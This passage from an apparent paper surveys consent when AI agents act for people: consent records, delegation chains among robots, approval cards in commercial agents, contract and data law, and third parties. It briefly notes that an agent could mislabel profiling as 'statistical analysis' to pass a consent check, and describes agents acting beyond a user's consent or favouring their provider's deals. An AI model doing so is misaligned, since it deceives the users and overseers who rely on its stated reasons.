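An agent can accept some clauses and dispute others. It then loses only the functions that the disputed clauses govern.

To demonstrate this, Kadaboina built two agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one that analyses data and one that wants marketing insights. The terms prohibited combining data to profile individual behaviour. When the marketing agent gave behavioural profiling as its purpose, the system blocked the request, and when it gave statistical analysis, the request went through. Kadaboina also used an automated checker to test nine properties of the design, such as that no agent uses a service without first having a consent record. All nine held, within limits of three policy versions, two versions of the agent's capabilities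 and four adherence events per consent. The checks on the records are quick. Validating a chain of 20 consent records took about 0.4 milliseconds, whereas a call to a remote agent typically takes 20 to 100. (The timings leave out network delays and the checking of signatures.)

The demonstration worked because the marketing agent was honest. If it had set out to profile customers and called this statistical analysis, it would have got the data. Kadaboina acknowledges that the design assumes good faith and that agents vouch for their own understanding, but argues that an agent that recorded a prohibition and then broke it would leave clear evidence of bad faith. That is a real advantage over a ticked box, but Kadaboina goes too far in describing adherence events as proof of compliance. They prove only that an agent wrote down a reason, which may not be the reason it acted on.

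The marketing agent's consent is also mostly not permissive. Its consent record commits it to restrictions on how it uses someone else's data, so it takes on duties, as people do when they sign a contract. Accepting the photo app's terms may both restrict Alice and permit the company to use her pictures. Either way, her agent's acceptance does not release the company from any duty it owes Ben, however carefully the agent documents it.

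More consent models should require a new consent record whenever the agent's underlying model, tools or instructions change, because the new version may interpret a clause differently from the version that accepted it. Ben's consent doesn't need to be renewed in this way, since he gave it to Alice and not to her program. But if he agreed because her old agent was careful, he would probably want to know that she had replaced it.

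### Permission passed along a chain

Apeiron describes a woman who lets her agent send out meeting invitations and lets other agents forward them. One of these agents invites someone she doesn't want. It is unclear whether she has given up her right to decide who comes. When there are several agents between a person and an action, it becomes hard to say where the person's consent ends.

In one scenario from *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026), a resident tells a household robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot delegates the kitchen to a second robot, which gets a third to throw out expired items. Each step seems reasonable, but most people wouldn't expect tidying to include getting rid of their belongings. Haklidir calls this consent chain degradation and gives four reasons to worry about it: robots often do things that nobody can undo, time passes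 between the consent and the action, robots further along the chain lack information about the conditions attached to the consent, and each robot adds its own interpretation of a vague instruction.

The word "degradation" is slightly misleading, because the resident's consent stays the same however many robots hear about it, and only their information about it gets worse. If the third robot throws out her jam, it acts outside her consent rather than on a weakened version of it.

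Haklidir's remedy begins with a record of who consented, to which kinds of action, where, for what period and with what exceptions. It also includes whether the robots may delegate, which by default they may not. A second component logs each delegation. The system then calculates a risk score and asks the person for consent again if the score is too high. Haklidir works through the calculation, using illustrative weights and values, for a patient who has agreed to "daily care" from a robot nurse. The nurse delegates the delivery of medicine to a pharmacy robot, which then has a bedside robot give the medicine to the patient.

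| Factor | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How irreversible the action is | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Time since consent (3 hours out of a maximum of 8) | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Length of the chain (3 out of a maximum of 5) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Vagueness of the consent | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.495 |

The threshold is 0.45, so the system asks the patient again. Moving a pillow scores only 0.215, and the robot goes ahead.

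If the medicine in the example arrives one hour after the patient gave consent instead of three, the score falls to 0.445, which is under the threshold, even though that consent never covered medication. Haklidir's system does detect that medication is missing from the list of permitted actions, but in the example this is only one factor among several. It should be enough to stop the robots, whatever the score. Haklidir already has one absolute rule like this: an irreversible action, such as a surgical incision, always needs the person's direct consent. The score is better suited to deciding when to double-check a permission that someone has actually given.

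Haklidir also disagrees with Apeiron and colleagues about how long consent lasts. Haklidir holds that it decays over time, while Apeiron and colleagues hold that it lasts until someone changes it or a condition ends it, as when a parent lets a child take the car and then goes to bed. Apeiron and colleagues seem right about the consent itself, since the child doesn't lose permission when the parent falls asleep. But the longer ago someone agreed, the more likely it is that they have changed their mind or that circumstances have changed, so old consent can be worth checking even when it is still valid.

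Haklidir has not built the system, and acknowledges that it can't detect coercion and that its records cover only one person's consent. If the first robot only inferred the person's consent, every later robot relies on a guess, which Haklidir calls consent fabrication. In a factory scenario, a worker has agreed to share her workspace with one robot, which gets another to change the layout around her. The system notifies her and waits for her to acknowledge the change, but she can acknowledge it without agreeing to it, and she may not feel free to refuse.

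The system doesn't yet handle withdrawal of consent either, which matters as much for pictures as for robots. Suppose Ben lets Alice have his picture printed for a photo book. Her agent sends it to a publisher's agent, which sends it to a printer's agent. If Ben then changes his mind, he will tell Alice, but the printer's agent won't be notified and will carry on. A log of every delegation would at least show Alice's agent whom to contact. Haklidir considers it an open engineering problem to get a withdrawal through a chain of robots in time to stop one that is already moving. In the photo book case, the printer's agent could check with Alice's agent before it starts the press.

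## AI agents that give, seek and rely on consent today

Companies now sell agents that could post Alice's picture, email it to her relatives or order the photo book. In September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents that it calls dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports OpenAI's claim that they can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements. They also work without being asked. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Reynar (2026), *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, a dot reads its user's connected apps in the background, with tools that can't change anything, and looks for ways to help. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. xAI sells a similar agent, Grok Bot, which has its own cloud computer and email address.

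Alice has to permit such an agent to use her accounts. The agent may then agree to other companies' terms on her behalf, and much of what it does will affect people who have never dealt with it.

### What the user lets the agent do

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings that a user may see when she connects an app such as email to ChatGPT.

| Setting | What ChatGPT may do without asking |
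|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing |
| Allow read actions | Read information, but not change anything |
| Allow low-risk actions | Low-risk actions |
| Allow all actions | Any action the app supports |

OpenAI says that actions such as sending a message, editing a file, making a purchase and sharing sensitive information may need more review. A user can't make "Allow all actions" the default for her whole account, but she may be able to choose it for a single app.

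Grok Bot relies more on an automated reviewer. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, updated in November 2026, the reviewer checks each action before the Bot takes it, and most actions then run without the user's involvement. If the reviewer doesn't approve an action, the Bot shows the user an approval card with the proposed action, and she can allow it once, always allow similar actions, or deny it. She can also turn off the reviewer and let the Bot act without these checks.

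OpenAI introduced a payment system for dots in November. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint, though OpenAI hopes to let agents do more of this themselves. Grok Bot, by contrast, can pay without a separate approval each time if the user has saved a card with it. A fingerprint check would have prevented the trouble with Ben's younger brother because it shows who approved the purchase, but it doesn't show that the person read the total.

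Neither the reviewer nor the user's silence counts as a yes on a Grok Bot card. A card from background work expires after 30 minutes, and the Bot doesn't take the action. This is the right rule, since a user who hasn't seen the card is like Ben when he hasn't read the group chat.

Approval cards protect people only if people read them. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. It also found that new users let the agent run without prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so people who turn off the prompts may still be paying attention.

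The 93% approval rate doesn't show how carefully users read the prompts. If they would object to 7 of every 100 requests, they would approve 93 even if they read every prompt carefully. If they would object to 30, they are approving at least 23 that they would have refused on a careful reading. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to include requests that users should refuse and count how many they do refuse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes experiments of this kind, which would vary when a prompt appears and what it shows, and measure how well people spot errors.

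Suppose an AI agent asks Alice for permission to send pictures of the inside of her house to everyone in her address book. It is the twentieth request she has answered that morning, and she taps "Allow" without reading it. Accounts of consent differ on whether she has consented.

- On Hurd's version of the mental view she hasn't, because she doesn't intend the agent to send the pictures.
- Alexander and Ferzan would need to know what she decided. If she thought "whatever it wants is fine", she may have consented. If she only wanted the card to go away, she made no decision about the pictures.
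- On Westen's version, indifference can be enough, but Alice isn't indifferent to who sees her house. She just doesn't know that the question has come up.
- On Dougherty's view and other hybrid accounts, her behaviour is clear enough, but she may lack the intention that consent also requires.
- For Bolinger, the tap is a good candidate for consent whatever Alice intended, since everyone knows what the button means.
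- Keiser would ask how far the tap lowers the risk of acting against Alice's wishes. If she taps "Allow" on everything, it doesn't lower it at all.
- Renzo would look for a decision behind the tap, and without one the agent is responding to a sign of nothing.

Bolinger's account favours the companies most, but even on her account they cannot rely on every tap. Reading a hundred cards a day is an undue burden, and a company that can see from its logs that a user approves every card within half a second has evidence against treating those taps as consent.

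Most plausibly, Alice has consented to the ordinary things she expects her agent to do, such as filing a receipt, but not to sending the pictures. This resembles Llewellyn's idea that customers give blanket assent to the reasonable terms of a standard form. If so, a card helps least when the agent proposes something the user wouldn't expect, which is when the user most needs it.

One response is to ask for consent less often. Shi and DiFranzo argue that constant requests lead to fatigue and "superficial consent", and that an agent should stop before the first step that is serious or hard to undo and show exactly what will change. For a payment, this means asking before the money is sent. *From Chat to Agent* (2026) proposes permissions that cover a single task. If Alice asks for a photo book, the agent could read her pictures and pay the printer, but would lose both permissions when the book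 arrived.

Task permissions seem better than an approval card for every step or a standing "always allow". Standing permission is difficult because someone has to decide what it covers. When a Grok Bot user taps "Always allow", the Bot saves a rule for similar actions, and an automated reviewer judges which actions are similar. Shi and DiFranzo use the term "autonomy creep" for the gradual widening of an agent's authority through defaults and remembered permissions.

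Withdrawing permission can also take more steps than users expect. Changing a setting in ChatGPT doesn't disconnect the app, and deleting a Grok Bot doesn't sign the user out of websites on its cloud computer. Someone who deletes her Bot has surely decided that it may no longer use her accounts, and deleting it expresses that decision, as the communicative view requires. But her other Bots share that computer, so they still have access to the accounts signed in there.

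### What the agent agrees to for the user

When the photo app changes its terms, Alice's agent may click "I agree". To do this with any effect it needs a power to change what she owes the company, which is more than a permission to use her account. (xAI advises users to set explicit limits on accepting legal terms, along with purchases and deletions.)

In the United States, the main rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. It allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a person, or with another party's electronic agent "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. The drafters had simple ordering systems in mind, but they anticipated autonomous programs in their comments and left courts free to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

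So Alice can't escape the photo app's terms just by proving she never saw them. But section 14 doesn't settle whether she authorised this agent to accept these terms, and other law determines the content of the contract. Another section of the Act lets people undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 prints instead of 10, if they had no chance to correct them. That section refers to errors by the individual, so it may not help Alice if her own agent makes the mistake.

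The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, offers a fuller account of authority. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone who sends an assistant to arrange overnight delivery by 10 a.m. for up to $100. If the assistant chooses a $95 courier over a $75 postal service because he reasonably doubts the post, he has acted within his *implied authority*, which covers what he reasonably understands the task to require. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself. An assistant can also have *apparent authority*. If his employer gives him a title and business card that suggest he can sign large contracts, a seller may hold the employer to one that the assistant had no authority to sign.

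An agent that is logged in as Alice and has her card details will look authorised to almost any shop. If courts apply it to software, the doctrine of apparent authority will often bind her to purchases she didn't want. A human assistant who exceeds his authority can be made to pay, which gives him a reason to be careful. A program has no money and can't be sued, so the loss has to fall on Alice, the seller or the company that made the agent.

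Riedl and Desai think that existing payment systems will deal with many of these mistakes, because a bank can often reverse a charge. That would help the man whose shopping agent paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. It would help less when an agent accepts terms of service. If Alice's agent accepts a clause that lets the photo app train software on her pictures, her bank can't undo the training.

They also point out that an agent may serve the company that provides it. Suppose a user wants something for under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450. It buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user got what she asked for, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The same could happen with terms. If one company owned both the photo app and Alice's agent, the agent would have good reason to click "I agree" quickly.

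European law reaches similar results in a different way. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, explains that the agent has no legal personality, so the person who consents is always a human being. The user is bound only if the agent acts within the authority she gave it, or within its apparent authority, and the website follows the rules for online contracts, such as giving her a chance to correct errors. Mistake, fraud and duress can still invalidate her consent. The EU's new digital identity wallet could make an agent's authority easier to check. It can hold an electronic statement that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person, which a shop could verify before a sale. This would protect both sides, since the shop would have no excuse for accepting a €500 order.

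Consent to the use of personal data is harder to give through an agent than consent to a contract. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines it as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's own wishes, and silence doesn't count. A single click by Alice's agent could therefore commit her to a contract without giving the company valid consent to use her data.

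Whether an agent's answer conveys Alice's consent depends partly on where the answer came from. If she told the agent to accept cookies that measure how people use a site and refuse those for advertising, it is passing on her choice. If it only predicts from her past behaviour that she would accept, she hasn't indicated a choice. In both cases, it is unclear whether the information condition is met. An agent can read every clause, as Kadaboina's Anumati requires, but Alice hasn't read any, and the GDPR doesn't state whether her agent's knowledge counts as hers.

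On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring websites to accept consent and refusals that a person's software sends automatically in a machine-readable form. The requirement, part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, would exempt media services. The package was still a proposal in April 2026, when *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the rules that apply to agents. Websites will have no duties under the package unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

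Earlier signals of this kind had little success. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) report in *From Clicks to Consensus* that Do Not Track, a browser signal that refused all tracking, failed because few browsers adopted it properly and nobody could make websites obey it. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, isn't available in Chrome or Safari and doesn't let people make different choices for different sites. A legal duty would make websites obey, and an agent could choose separately for each site. But machine-readable consent would still be no better informed than the person who set it up.

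An agent that only refuses consent is less worrying. California already lets people use an authorised agent to make requests about their data, and an agent that wrongly opts Alice out of data sharing does her little harm, because she can opt back in. If it wrongly opts her in, the company may have shared her data before she notices. An agent could therefore reasonably refuse on weak evidence of her wishes but accept only on her instructions.

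The website may also object to the agent itself. In November 2025, as Rida recounts, Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had improperly entered customers' accounts and disguised itself as a human visitor. Perplexity disputes this. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, report that a preliminary injunction in the case points towards a test that would require an agent to have authorisation from both the user and the platform. They argue instead that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. In their view, the agent needs no entitlement of its own because it is only exercising the user's.

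That principle oversimplifies consent. If Ben invites Alice to dinner, she can't send her cousin instead, because Ben's consent covered only her, but she can bring her glasses. Whether Amazon's permission covers Alice's agent depends on whether the agent is more like the cousin or the glasses, and an agent that browses, chooses and pays by itself resembles both in some ways. Since Amazon's terms restrict automated access, it is hard to argue that Amazon has consented. The better argument for Pattison and colleagues is that a large platform should not be free to refuse without a good reason, which is a claim about fair regulation. They allow for restrictions that prevent concrete harm by the least restrictive means.

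### People who never dealt with the agent

Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks what happens to the data of a user's family and employer when an agent reads her calendar and email. Ben may have emailed Alice from hospital to tell her what was wrong with him. If she lets a dot read her inbox in the background, it reads his email too.

It isn't obvious that this wrongs Ben. People who send email know that spam filters scan it, and few would call that a breach of confidence. But a dot can also use what it reads. Ben will probably be pleased if it suggests that Alice send flowers, but he may not be if it drafts a cheerful post about his operation. Companies tend to treat reading as the safest thing an agent does because it changes nothing. That reasoning holds for Alice's accounts, but it overlooks that other people wrote most of what is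 in an inbox.

Current approval systems ask the user, even when the claim that needs waiving is someone else's. Suppose Alice, Ben and Carla share a group chat with Grok Bot, and Alice asks it to publish a party picture that Ben is in. If an approval card appears, only Alice can approve it, because the Bot is answering her message. The others see that the card is waiting for her. This sensibly stops Ben from spending Alice's money, but it also gives him no way to approve or refuse the use of his picture, and her approval can't waive his claim.

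Shi and DiFranzo examined how well public documents deal with such people. They collected 63 documents published since 2020. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They chose documents with enough detail to analyse, so the sample isn't representative. One person coded each document for whether it clearly described various features of an agent system. The table gives some of the results.

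| Feature | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent uses | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Limits of its authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| A check before a serious action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 5 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 3 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

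Only one document described a clear way to challenge an action, and it was about designing AI in general, not about a working agent. So at most one of the 30 documents with clear effects on third parties can have described one. Shi and DiFranzo add that the 30 rarely mentioned notifying the people affected, but they did not code for notice, so this is their impression rather than a count.

The contrast is striking but easy to overstate. As Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge, the study measures what public documents reveal, and no second person checked the coding. None of the 46 research papers clearly described a complaints procedure, but a paper that tests whether an agent can change an airline booking has little reason to describe one, and the airline may well have one. The 17 other sources are better evidence because some were written for people who use or supervise agents. Only one of the 17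 clearly described a way to challenge an action. A useful follow-up would repeat the study on the support pages of agents that people can now buy.

### Notice, agency law and assemblies

Shi and DiFranzo propose that people affected by an agent's action should get a notice with a reference number, the authority the agent claimed, the organisation responsible and a way to have the action corrected. If Alice's agent cancelled a trip she was taking with Carla, Carla could use the notice to challenge the cancellation without seeing Alice's conversation with the agent.

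Such notices require records, and keeping records can become surveillance. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, describes this as a paradox. Tracing a medical agent's mistake, for example, requires a log that may contain intimate facts about patients. Shi and DiFranzo propose showing each person only the action that involved them and limiting how long anyone keeps the record. This reduces the problem, but somebody still has to hold the full record while it exists.

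A notice sent after the agent acts also comes too late for consent. A notice sent beforehand is more useful because the person can refuse, but the agent still can't treat silence as a yes.

Drawing on agency law, Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they work for. Disclosure would help a restaurant, for example, tell a regular customer's agent from a bot that books tables to resell them. Without it, the restaurant can't know whom it is dealing with, so it can't give informed consent to the booking.

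This remedy suits people who do business with the agent better than people like Ben. The third party in agency law is typically a buyer or seller, who can ask questions and walk away. Loyalty could make things worse for Ben, because an agent that puts Alice's interests first would post his picture whenever she benefited. Riedl and Desai limit loyalty only where an action would break the law, and posting an unflattering picture of a friend is often legal. An agent that respects consent must also refuse to breach duties Alice owes to others, even when she wants it to. Human agents generally have a conscience that keeps them from breaching such duties, and they know they can be held liable.

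Kyi and colleagues propose a more radical option, a *consent assembly*, for cases where companies can't ask everyone. It would work like a citizens' assembly. The organisers would invite perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then select 30 to 200 volunteers who together resembled the wider population. The members would hear from companies and independent experts, discuss the proposal, and accept it, reject it or accept it with conditions. Only recommendations with at least 75% agreement would go forward.

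In one of their imagined cases, a start-up wants to buy images that people have uploaded to several websites and train an AI model on them. Many of the images show untagged people who have no account, so the websites can't find them to ask for consent. An assembly of users and non-users considers the plan. A separate assembly of women and racialised people also considers it, because AI systems have often harmed these groups. The main assembly refuses because people who uploaded images years ago could not have foreseen this use.

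Kyi and colleagues present this as a design for the future. An outside expert on citizens' assemblies reviewed it, but nobody has yet held a consent assembly. The design also faces legal obstacles, since consent under the GDPR must come from each person individually. Kyi and colleagues suggest starting with industry codes of conduct, which the regulation already provides for, and perhaps later making an assembly's decision a new legal ground for using data.

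The main objection is that even a large majority can't waive other people's claims. Separate assemblies for vulnerable groups reduce the number of people overruled, but a woman hiding from a violent relative can be outvoted in an assembly of women too. Such an assembly gives something closer to a democratic decision than to consent. That may be a good basis for a rule, and Kyi and colleagues are right that it would be better informed than millions of clicks on cookie banners.

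An assembly could be more useful for deciding what people have a claim to. Reasonable people disagree about whether people in the background of a party photo have a claim against its publication, and a company can't settle this by asking the person who took it. An assembly might also agree on which signals count as consent. If that decision became widely known, it could help create the kind of public convention that Bolinger's account requires. Each person would still decide whether to give those signals.

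None of this is necessary for a picture of five friends, because Alice's agent can find out who they are. Kyi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people negotiating privacy settings for shared devices reached agreement in 97.5% of the scenarios, in just over three minutes. Friends in a group chat could probably reach agreement too.

The agent would need a way to ask them. Since October 2026, some users have been able to exchange text messages with their dots, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) specify that a dot can text only its own user. With Alice's approval, it could still email Ben from her account. To protect users from hidden instructions, Grok Bot's reviewer doesn't treat text in an email or on a web page as a request from the user. Ben's reply would raise a problem for designers, because a good agent shouldn't take orders from him, but it should stop if he writes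 "please don't post it", even if Alice has already tapped "Allow".
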